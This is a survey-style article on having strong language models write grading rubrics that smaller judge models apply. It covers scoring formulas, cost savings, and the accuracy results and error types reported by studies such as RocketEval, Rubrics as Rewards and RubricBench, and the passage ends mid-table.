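# Strong models writing rubrics for weaker judges to apply

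## What does it mean for one model to write a rubric and another to apply it?

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. AI developers borrowed the idea from education to grade what large language models (LLMs) write. Much of what people ask these models for, such as medical advice, a summary or a research report, has no single right answer that a program could check for. Developers therefore have a second LLM do the grading, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Without a rubric, the judge must work out what a good response would contain and then decide whether the response qualifies. A different, more capable model can do the first step beforehand by writing a rubric, which the judge then applies.

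The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives separate scores for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes/no propositions. Rubrics also differ in scope. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that packages ten published methods, distinguishes checklists that cover a whole dataset from those written for one prompt. Only a rubric written for one prompt, called an instance-specific rubric, can contain the answer to a particular question.

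The rubric author writes the criteria, and the applying judge, usually a smaller and cheaper model, checks responses against them. The graded model produces the responses, and developers call it the policy when they train it on the resulting scores. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a typical recent example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three to five criteria for each of 2,560 prompts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B applies them, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B is the policy. The rubric author can also be a person, or the same model can write and apply the rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) compares judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with one written by people.

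Pipelines differ in what they give the model that writes the rubric. *MatrixReward* gives it the prompt and four existing responses. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives it only the instruction, so it has to infer what a good response needs. Other pipelines give it a reference answer, which is a response already accepted as good.

### One prompt from start to finish

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o about 20,000 medical prompts, each with a reference answer, and told it to write criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. Each criterion had a category (essential, important, optional or pitfall) and a weight, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Later work has reused both the design and the data.

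One of the prompts is about a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the acidity) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends only about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

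GPT-4o turned this into seven criteria. Four of them appear below, with the verdicts on two invented responses. Response A calculates 780 mEq, notes that such a large deficit means severe acidosis and requires caution, then recommends giving the whole 780 mEq within four hours. Response B recommends 150 mEq over four hours and explains that a partial dose avoids overcorrection, but shows no formula and does not interpret the base deficit.

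| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight as written | Weight in training | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains that the first dose is partial, to avoid overcorrection | Important | 4 | 0.7 | no | yes |
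| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis needing caution | Optional | 2 | 0.3 | yes | no |

The judge that applies the rubric, here the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, reads the prompt, one response and one criterion at a time, and answers yes or no. This requires very little medical knowledge. To check the second criterion, the judge looks for a number and a time span, so that item is an answer-key criterion. "The dose is safe" would be a judgment criterion, because the judge would need to know the pharmacology itself.

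A weighted sum then turns the verdicts into a score:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained with one fixed weight per category instead of the weights GPT-4o wrote. With the fixed weights, Response A scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 3.0 = 0.43 and Response B scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 3.0 = 0.57. GPT-4o's weights give 0.44 and 0.56, so the choice makes little difference in this example.

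Response A recommends five times the dose in the reference answer but scores just 0.14 below the other response, which is a worryingly small gap. The instructions to GPT-4o describe a response as invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but the formula only gives essential criteria more weight.

With equal weights the two responses would tie at 0.5. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) makes the general point that, under equal weights, several minor criteria about tone or formatting can together outweigh the one that decides whether the response is good. The practical effect is less clear. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy on rubrics without importance labels. It scored 38.8% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, while a policy trained with the labels scored 37.2%.

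The seventh bicarbonate criterion is a pitfall. It describes an omission (no warning about overcorrection) and has a weight of −1. If that weight went directly into the formula, the denominator would shrink to 21, and a response that met the six positive criteria and avoided the pitfall would score 22/21, more than full marks. For training, Gunjal and colleagues rephrased pitfalls as things a good response avoids and gave them a positive weight. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the same conversion when they reused the data in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

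### Other ways to combine the verdicts

There are two main alternatives to the weighted sum. In holistic scoring, the judge reads the response and the complete rubric together and returns a single rating, for instance from 1 to 10. The judge can then give Response A a low rating for a fivefold overdose, whatever else the response got right. But it has to recognise that the overdose is serious, and the rubric was supposed to supply that kind of knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues tried both weighted sums and holistic scoring, and policies trained on holistic ratings did best overall. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle.

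Under the all-must-pass rule, by contrast, a response passes only if it meets every criterion, so responses A and B both fail. The rule suits tasks in which any flaw is disqualifying, but small error rates on individual criteria compound. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that if each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5% of correct responses, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of correct responses pass, even though no single criterion looks faulty on inspection.

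Their experiments show how much the results depend on the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote checklists for grading security reports on simulated cloud systems, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied them. Under all-must-pass, 5.6% of the correct reports passed. Allowing one "no" per report, without changing any verdicts, raised that to 69.4%. The looser rule also passes any flawed report that fails only one criterion. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether responses were faithful to their source texts, 41% of the faithful responses passed when ten criteria were applied under all-must-pass. When Sonnet read the same ten criteria as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, 75% passed.

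Rewarding a response only when it meets every criterion can still be the better way to train a model. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, once with this all-or-nothing reward and once with a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met. The model scored 58.1% on their benchmark with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.6% with the fractional one. The benchmark also counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward matched how the model was scored. Even so, the fractional reward led to better results on instructions carried over from earlier turns of a conversation, 64.4% to 56.4%.

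### Why split the work

The main reason to split the work is to save money. The author runs once per prompt and the judge runs once per response, and there are usually far more responses than prompts. Suppose a call to the author or an equally strong judge costs 50 units, and a call to a weak judge costs 1. Grading 100 responses to one prompt with the strong judge costs 100 × 50 = 5,000 units. Having the author write a rubric and the weak judge apply it costs 50 + 100 × 1 = 150 units.

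For a single response, the split costs slightly more, 51 against 50. It costs less from the second response on, and the saving approaches a factor of 50 as the number of responses grows. If the weak judge needs a separate call for each of seven criteria, 100 responses cost 750, still under a sixth of what the strong judge would cost. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar saving in measured prices. It puts 1,000 runs of a benchmark at about $3,400 with GPT-4o as judge and $71 with a small model using GPT-4o's checklists, which cost under $3 to produce.

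Training reuses each rubric many times. *MatrixReward* draws eight responses per prompt and goes through its prompts three times, so each rubric is applied to 24 responses. At the illustrative prices, that comes to 74 units per prompt instead of 1,200. Even a judge that is small by current standards can use a lot of computing. Xie and colleagues logged about 25 hours of judging time in one training run with an eight-billion-parameter judge.

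Splitting the work also means that the judge grades every response to a prompt against the same written standard, which people can read and correct before grading starts. A small judge can run on a laboratory's own machines, where no outside provider can change or withdraw it. But the cost comparison is only meaningful if a weak judge with a rubric grades about as well as the strong judge it replaces.

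### What the scores are for, and how researchers test them

In evaluation, the scores rank models or show developers where a model falls short. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each update to its parameters makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

Researchers mostly use four measures to test whether a judge's scores are any good:

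- Accuracy on preference pairs is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the response known to be better above the worse one; guessing gives 50%.
- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, is the match between the judge's ordering of several models and a trusted ordering such as one from human votes; 1 means identical and 0 unrelated.
- Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers and not from who graded them; at 1 the judges are interchangeable.
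- Macro-F1 measures yes/no verdicts on single criteria by computing F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for "met" and "not met" and averaging the two.

Plain accuracy is misleading when most criteria are met. If responses meet 80% of the criteria, a judge that answers "yes" to everything is 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced accuracy for the same purpose. This averages the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so the same judge would score 50%.

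Intraclass correlation measures how closely judges agree, but Lin (2026) warns that "judges can agree and all be wrong". In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin had a frontier model extract answers and marking schemes from Taiwanese national examinations once, then had cheap models do all the repeated grading. The cheap judges agreed closely. To check that they were also accurate, Lin had them grade blank answer sheets, which scored zero every time, and the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. This check works because an examination board had already settled the right answers.

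Often nobody has checked that the rubric is correct. If the reference answer in the bicarbonate example had recommended 300 mEq by mistake, the second criterion would have required 300, and every judge applying it faithfully would have failed Response B. Even when the reference answer is correct, the rest of the rubric may not be. For one chemistry prompt in the data of Gunjal and colleagues, the one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote seven criteria for this prompt. One restates the reference answer and the other six go beyond it, including one with a weight of 4 on how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" in the question that o3-mini copied into the rubric.

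A weak judge that grades well with a strong model's rubric may have gained the information it lacked to tell a good response from a bad one. Or it may only be applying the strong model's judgment thousands of times at low cost, in which case anyone who relies on the grades is trusting the strong model rather than the judge.

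## How much do weak judges improve when given a strong model's checklist?

RocketEval is one of the most thorough tests of whether a strong model's checklist makes a small judge accurate. It used models from 2024, so its scores are out of date, but the experiments are still worth examining in detail because the checklist's content is only one of several sources of the improvement.

### How RocketEval works

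GPT-4o reads a prompt and a reference response, then writes five to ten yes/no questions. It is instructed to include the expected content in the questions, such as a particular answer, instead of just asking whether the answer is correct. For an engineering problem about a pressurised cylinder, one question is whether the response uses the right formula for tangential stress and arrives at 375 MPa.

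A small judge then answers each question in a separate call, without seeing its answers to the others. Wei and colleagues had found that small judges were erratic. When they put the same checklist questions to Qwen2-1.5B three times (the number before the B gives a model's size in billions of parameters), its answers were inconsistent on more than half of them. RocketEval therefore ignores the written answer and uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

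score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" a probability of 0.30, the score is 0.6. A nearly certain judge might give a score of 0.95, although both judges would have written "Yes". The response's grade is the average score over all the questions.

An optional last step uses grades that people or a strong model have already given to some responses. For each prompt, a statistical model uses these grades to estimate how much each question should count. In the cylinder problem, the two stress calculations get weights of 0.296 and 0.272, while finding the inner radius gets 0.069. The final grade blends the statistical model's score with the plain average, and relies more on the average when the existing grades for a prompt barely differ.

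Wei and colleagues ran two main tests. In the first, the judge graded pairs of responses from the MT-Bench benchmark, and the researchers counted how often it agreed with people on which response was better or whether the two were tied. Random guessing would match people 33.3% of the time, and people agree with each other 64.7% of the time. In the second, they ranked twelve models by the judge's average grades on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user queries, and compared that ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous responses. "Own analysis" in the table means that the judge wrote an assessment of the response before rating it from 1 to 10.

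| Judge | Agreement on pairs: own analysis | Checklist | Checklist and labels | Rank correlation: own analysis | Checklist | Checklist and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 57.8% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 57.9% | 57.3% | 0.818 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.4% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 0.035 | 0.622 | 0.825 |
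| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 33.6% | 41.9% | 0.133 | −0.357 | 0.846 |

GPT-4o, writing its own analysis, scored 66.6% and 0.979.

The best-known result, Gemma-2-2B's correlation of 0.965, does not depend on the labels. Neither do the gains on pairs, where adding labels lowered agreement for eight of the 13 small judges. Labels mainly improve the rankings of the smallest judges. Llama-3.2-1B's checklist answers put the twelve models in partly reversed order, and on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, its correlation was −0.727. Adding labels from GPT-4o raised the Arena-Hard correlation to 0.979. A judge whose answers produce a reversed ranking has not understood the checklist, so the high correlation in that case comes from the labels.

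Wei and colleagues put the cost of judging with Llama-3-8B and the checklists at 2% of GPT-4o's over 1,000 runs of the benchmark. For Gemma-2-2B the figure is 0.8%, but it rises to 9% over only ten runs because the one-off cost of the checklists is spread across fewer runs.

### What the checklist adds, and what the scoring adds

In the prompts that Wei and colleagues published, the judges writing their own analysis were already given a reference answer on MT-Bench and a complete checklist on WildBench, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The ranking results therefore compare two ways of using a checklist, rather than judging with and without one. Small judges did much better when they answered one question at a time and the researchers read off the probabilities.

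The probabilities matter a lot when the judge grades responses one at a time. When Wei and colleagues used the written "Yes" or "No" instead, Gemma-2-2B's agreement with people fell from 57.9% to 49.6%. Qwen2-1.5B's fell from 56.2% to 31.2%, which is worse than guessing and almost the same as with its own analysis. Mistral-7B did worse with plain yes/no answers (47.4%) than with no checklist questions (55.3%). This is probably partly because plain answers often give two responses the same grade, and a tie counts as an error whenever people had a preference.

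Xie and colleagues tested this step more recently with Qwen3 judges, using GPT-4o's verdicts on single criteria as the standard. Reading the judge's probabilities worked better than reading its written verdict at all four sizes they tried. On science rubrics, it raised macro-F1 from 0.443 to 0.449 for the 1.7B judge and from 0.496 to 0.738 for the 4B judge. A small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations did even better.

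The content of the questions matters too. Wei and colleagues replaced the tailored questions with six fixed ones about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. Llama-3-8B agreed with people 46.9% of the time with the fixed questions and 63.8% with the tailored ones. The fixed questions also did worse than the judge's own analysis.

### Ranking models is easier than judging responses

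Gemma-2-2B's correlation of 0.965 and its 57.9% agreement on pairs describe the same method, and the first sounds far more impressive. For twelve models, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / 1,716

where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Swapping two neighbours adds 2 to the sum of squares. A correlation of 0.965 is therefore equivalent to five such swaps, and GPT-4o's 0.979 to three. Wei and colleagues had also chosen models whose Arena ratings were clearly apart, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Gemma-2B, which makes them easier to put in order.

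Much of the high correlation comes from averaging over many prompts. If a judge prefers the better model's response on only 55% of prompts and its errors are independent, it will still put that model ahead more than 99.9% of the time over 1,024 prompts. Averaging also helps cruder methods. With the six fixed questions, Llama-3-8B reached a correlation of 0.972, close to its 0.979 with tailored ones. Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.951 by giving a score without any analysis, and 0.944 with RocketEval.

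Averaging cannot remove a bias that points the same way on every prompt. When Wei and colleagues ranked 50 models with three small judges, every model placed far from its human ranking belonged to the Llama series.

More recently, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had three small judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini) each grade three frontier models on 615 business questions, using a checklist and a reference solution. The choice of judge made no significant difference to how the models compared. This gives some support for using small judges to build leaderboards, although the study compared only three models. It is weaker evidence for using them in reinforcement learning, which depends on the scores of individual responses.

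### Borrowing GPT-4o's analysis

Before building RocketEval, Wei and colleagues wanted to know why small judges do badly. They replaced the small judge's analysis of each WildBench response with GPT-4o's and let the small judge choose the score. Then they converted the scores into wins, losses and ties between pairs of responses, and measured agreement with GPT-4o and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two strong models agreed with each other 60.7% of the time.

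| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o: own analysis | With GPT-4o's analysis | Gain | Agreement with Claude: own analysis | With GPT-4o's analysis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 36.4% | 70.3% | 33.9 | 36.4% | 58.2% | 21.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 45.0% | 76.6% | 31.6 | 45.3% | 60.3% | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 74.0% | 25.6 | 49.2% | 61.0% | 11.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.3% | 74.9% | 15.6 | 62.0% | 63.4% | 1.4 |
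| Qwen2-72B | 61.4% | 74.0% | 12.6 | 62.3% | 62.9% | 0.6 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that small judges can score well once they have a good analysis, and that their weakness is in producing one. This is plausible, but the judges may just have been repeating GPT-4o's verdicts, which would explain the results at least as well. GPT-4o's analysis lists the strengths and weaknesses of the response being scored, so GPT-4o has more or less graded it already. A judge that copied GPT-4o's verdicts perfectly would agree with Claude 60.7% of the time, and the three small judges did so between 58.2% and 61.0% of the time.

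The copying is clearest in the two large judges. Their agreement with GPT-4o rose by 13 to 16 points, while their agreement with Claude barely changed. They already agreed with Claude about as much as GPT-4o did, and the borrowed analysis mostly moved them towards GPT-4o's particular judgments. For Qwen2-1.5B, roughly a third of the gain in agreement with GPT-4o (12.1 of 33.9 points) was not matched by a gain in agreement with Claude. For the 7B and 8B judges, that share was a little over half.

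The rest is a real improvement in the verdicts, at least by an outside standard. The correlation between Qwen2-1.5B's ranking of the twelve models and human votes was 0.035 when it wrote its own analysis and 0.958 when it used GPT-4o's. But copying a good judge also produces better verdicts, so this doesn't show that the small model got better at judging. Agreement with Claude is also an imperfect standard, since two strong models can make the same mistakes.

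A checklist leaves less room for this kind of copying. GPT-4o writes it without seeing the responses that the small judge will grade, so it cannot contain a verdict on any of them, though it can still contain GPT-4o's opinion of what a good response includes. RocketEval's agreement with people on MT-Bench is therefore better evidence than the borrowed-analysis experiment, even though its gains are smaller.

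### Judge size in Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues ran the simpler comparison that RocketEval lacks. They had each judge rate answers from 1 to 10, both with and without a rubric. They used 3,027 pairs of answers to health questions. Clinicians had approved the better answer in each pair, and OpenAI's o3 had made the worse one by deliberately damaging a copy, for example by removing a safety warning or making specific advice vague. Rubrics raised accuracy at every judge size, and small judges gained the most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less.

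This is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but much weaker evidence about its size in ordinary grading. The reference answers were probably the same clinician-approved answers. If so, the rubric listed the contents of the better answer, and the judge had to notice what o3 had cut. Real pairs of responses rarely differ in ways that match a rubric so closely.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with each judge. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them, a gain of 4.7 points. The gain was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with the 32B judge and 0.1 with the 14B judge (from 24.9% to 25.0%). The smallest judge gained the most, but gains didn't fall steadily as judge size increased. With rubrics, the 7B judge trained a better policy than the 14B and 32B judges did. Gunjal and colleagues describe the rubric-based scores as more tightly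 clustered across judges, but the range shrank only from 3.4 points to 2.9. They give no margin of error, and I would not read much into differences of about a point.

*EvoLM* (2026) also shows that a better policy does not imply a more accurate judge. It trained an 8B model to write both rubrics and responses, while a frozen Qwen3 judge applied the rubrics. On JudgeBench, a test of judging ability, scores rose from 34.0% for the 0.6B judge to 62.3% for the 14B one. Yet the best policy came from training with the 1.7B judge. It averaged 69.3% over a range of tests, against 66.5–69.0% for policies trained with the larger judges. One suggested explanation is that larger judges tolerate vague criteria, so the rubric writer has less need to be precise.

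### Studies that found little or no benefit

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges, from 7B models up to GPT-4o itself, with and without checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six styles. Each judge evaluated every item ten times, and the researchers combined the results.

On 885 pairs of responses, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. But the small judges improved only slightly, and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest, was one of the two exceptions. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only where a judge's repeated votes disagreed, which led to a statistically significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist style.

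When the judges rated single responses from 1 to 5, selective use of checklists brought no significant improvement in any of the 48 combinations. Every judge's best and worst settings both used a checklist, so a badly chosen style of checklist could be worse than none. These results are weaker evidence against checklists than they seem, because they rest on only 250 responses and the human graders agreed poorly with each other (their correlation was 0.353 on the easier half). Furuhashi and colleagues also inspected the checklist items that had most reduced agreement with people and judged more than 85% of them reasonable.

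RAND, a research organisation, published a second sceptical study in April 2026. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of grading against expert scores. The simplest, which puts the complete rubric in one prompt and asks for one score, usually did best. However, every method started from a rubric that experts had written, so the study can show whether breaking up a rubric helps, but not whether having one does. The headline result is an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline. The baseline used the same kind of single prompt with older or smaller judge models, so that improvement comes from changing the model.

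The method closest to RocketEval checks one item at a time and adds up the points. On 48 biology answers with up to 22 criteria each, it helped the smaller judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error fell from 26.3% of the scale to 15.5%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 17.5% to 14.8%. GPT-4.1's error rose slightly, from 12.0% to 14.4%. With so few answers, only Haiku's change is larger than the margin of error. On a second biology benchmark, where the judges graded logs of AI agents ordering DNA, checking items separately was worse for all five judges.

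Having a model restructure the rubric was worse still. When OpenAI's o4-mini split a rubric for harmful responses into criteria and subcriteria, Haiku's error rose from 13.3% to 38.7%. Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default but suggest trying item-by-item grading for small models or long lists of criteria.

### When a checklist helps

These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the judges that gained most were the ones that did worst on their own. In RocketEval, Gemma-2-2B started near chance and gained 20 points, while Mistral-Nemo started at 57.8% and gained 5.4 points. Dev and colleagues found the same pattern on their biology answers. But a judge can be too weak to benefit much, as Llama-3.2-1B gained almost nothing without labels. Even a 7B model can struggle to apply criteria. In *RubricEval* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B reached only about 65% balanced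 accuracy on easy criteria, compared with about 90% for large open models and 50% for guessing.

A checklist's usefulness also depends on whether it gives the judge new information. GPT-4o saw a reference response when it wrote RocketEval's questions, and in Lin's exam-grading study the marking scheme contained the official answers. Furuhashi and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the prompt, and many of its questions restated it. For a request to rewrite an email more professionally, one question was whether the email kept a professional tone throughout. Any judge that had read the request would already check for that. The RAND methods that broke up a rubric could add even less, because the judge could already see the experts' criteria.

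Test difficulty explains some of the remaining difference. Gunjal and colleagues used deliberately damaged answers, whereas Furuhashi and colleagues included pairs designed to mislead LLM judges.

Newer judges have been only partly tested. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared Qwen judges on health questions using no criteria, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared across many questions, and criteria written for each question. The question-specific criteria worked best, and the general ones often produced ties because both the good and bad answers met them. But physicians wrote the question-specific criteria, so the study didn't test criteria written by a strong model. The comparison also strongly favoured question-specific criteria, because a Qwen3 model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions, which made them likely to miss the right ones.

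Today's cheap judges may have less to gain from a checklist. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), nearly all the cheap judges came close to the best frontier judge at deciding whether a proof passed, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Their grades for proof quality were weaker, correlating with human scores at 0.62–0.68, against 0.715 for Claude Opus. If checklists still help judges like these, the improvement is more likely to appear in graded scores than in pass/fail decisions.

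## What do weak judges still get wrong when the criteria are good?

A wrong grade can come from a bad rubric or from a judge that applies a good rubric badly. *RubricBench* includes a test that isolates the judge's errors. For each of 1,147 pairs of responses, experts wrote two to ten yes/no criteria from the prompt alone. A judge then used these criteria to choose the better response. The pairs are deliberately hard. In many of them, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone.

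With human criteria, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 73.4% of the time and Gemini-3-Flash 85.3%. Five other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, scored between 82.5% and 84.9%. All seven did far worse with criteria they had written themselves. Accuracy with human criteria seems to level off near 85%, and a bigger model doesn't always do better, since Gemini-3-Pro scored below Gemini-3-Flash.

Good criteria don't make up for a weak judge. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two of the human criteria per prompt, while GPT-4o-mini scored 72.7% with eight. Results also depend on how the judge applies the criteria. Three published methods of applying the human criteria, all with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, scored from 80.6% to 85.3%.

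### Four ways to misapply a good rubric

*RubricBench* sorts the judges' mistakes into four types and gives one case of each:

- Treating a binding criterion as optional. A user needed a complete replacement for a function that generates random planets. One response supplied the whole function and the other only a fragment. The judge noted that the fragment failed the requirement, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.
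- Reweighting the criteria. A prompt called for a screenplay with a real NFL quarterback. One response was a screenplay about an invented player. The other named a real quarterback, but placed him in college football and was not a screenplay. The judge noted that both missed the NFL requirement, then picked the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria.
- Inventing a tie-break. Two pieces of advice about drinking water met every criterion. The judge preferred one because it fitted better with "healthy hydration practices", which no criterion mentioned.
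- Refusing to reject. A user wanted Java code that converts every possible SQL database query into a MongoDB query, which is not feasible. One response did not compile. The other compiled but had comments where the conversion code should have been. The judge chose it because it compiled, although it did not do the job.

In these cases the judge mostly checks the criteria correctly but makes mistakes when it turns the results into a choice. The test is partly responsible, because the human criteria have no weights, which makes counting them reasonable, and the judge must pick one of two responses and cannot reject both. *RubricBench* does not report how often each mistake occurs, so it is unclear how much of the missing 15% these mistakes explain. Some of it is probably real disagreement about which response is better.

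A formula can make the final choice instead. The ReVeR system in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* divides criteria into hard rules, which a response either meets or fails, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100:

score = number of hard rules met + (average principle score / 101)

The second term is always below 1, so a good explanation can never outweigh a hard rule. If the two planet responses were otherwise equal, the complete function would win. The formula would not settle the quarterback case, because it counts all hard rules equally. The formula still depends on the judge's scores for the principles. Across several benchmarks, 41–42% of pairs tied on hard rules, and in those pairs the average principle score favoured the better response only 58–59% of the time.

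### Errors on single criteria

Judges also make mistakes on individual yes/no verdicts. *RubricEval* measures these mistakes on 3,486 combinations of a prompt, a response and a criterion that people wrote or checked. It includes only criteria on which four strong judges disagreed when they read the whole checklist at once. A case counts as easy if the four agreed when they judged the criterion on its own, and hard if they still disagreed. Two reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1) decided the labels for the hard cases.

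GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy cases but 56.0% on the hard ones, barely better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on the hard cases, at 55.7%. o3 had the best score on the hard cases, 84.8%, but it had helped set the labels. Gemini-3-Pro, which had not, reached 83.0%. These figures need some caution because people agreed with only 85% of the labels in a sample of 160.

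Weak judges still make some surprisingly basic mistakes. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of things in a response, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right on 94.7%.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how the developer asks for the verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist in one call and 82.2% when it judged one criterion at a time. Qwen2.5-32B improved from 69.9% to 77.4%. Both models were also more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. RAND's study found that a single prompt usually worked best, but it measured the error in the final grade, where mistakes on separate criteria can cancel out.

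### Reading the verdict from inside the judge

A small judge may contain information that its written answer does not reflect. Xie and colleagues tested this with their classifier of internal activations, called a probe. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The probe takes the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks whether a response meets a criterion, and computes

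P(criterion met) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are values the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model stays unchanged.

The probe learned from about 18,000 verdicts by GPT-4o on science rubrics. The table shows how well each method matched GPT-4o on new questions, measured by macro-F1. The last column shows results for judges that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts and then asked for a written answer.

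| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe | Written verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 |

The 1.7B judge's score of 0.835 is nearly as high as the agreement between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 in a similar check (0.853). But the probe learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, unlike the first two methods, so fine-tuning is the fairer comparison. Fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap between the written verdict and the probe for the 1.7B judge, but very little of it for the 8B judge.

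Most mistakes in the 1.7B judge's written verdicts came from being too generous. It wrongly marked a criterion as met in 33.7% of all decisions and wrongly marked one as unmet in 4.2%. For example, one question asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the response was a single phrase about hydrogen turning into helium through fusion. One criterion required an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy. The judge marked it as met, apparently because the response was on topic, while the probe and GPT-4o marked it as unmet. Across all decisions, the probe's errors were more balanced, with 6.7% wrongly marked as met and 9.0% wrongly marked as unmet.

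A probe trained on only 50 questions still reached 0.767. A classifier that simple cannot learn much science from 50 questions, which suggests that the 1.7B model already had most of the relevant information. But the data contained just two responses per question, the reference answer and one by Qwen3-4B, so the probe may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other models, its score fell to 0.741. It probably scored lower still on the new responses alone, because half of the enlarged set consisted of the original ones. Even so, the probe did far better than the judge's written verdicts, which scored 0.394 on the same enlarged set.

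### Training a policy with the small judge

Xie and colleagues then used these judges to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts, changing only the judge between runs. For the 1.7B judge they fitted a new probe on GPT-4o's verdicts for 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. GPT-4o graded the resulting policies on 100 other prompts.

| Judge during training | Policy score | 95% confidence interval |
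|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B with probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B with probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B with probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B with probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B with written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

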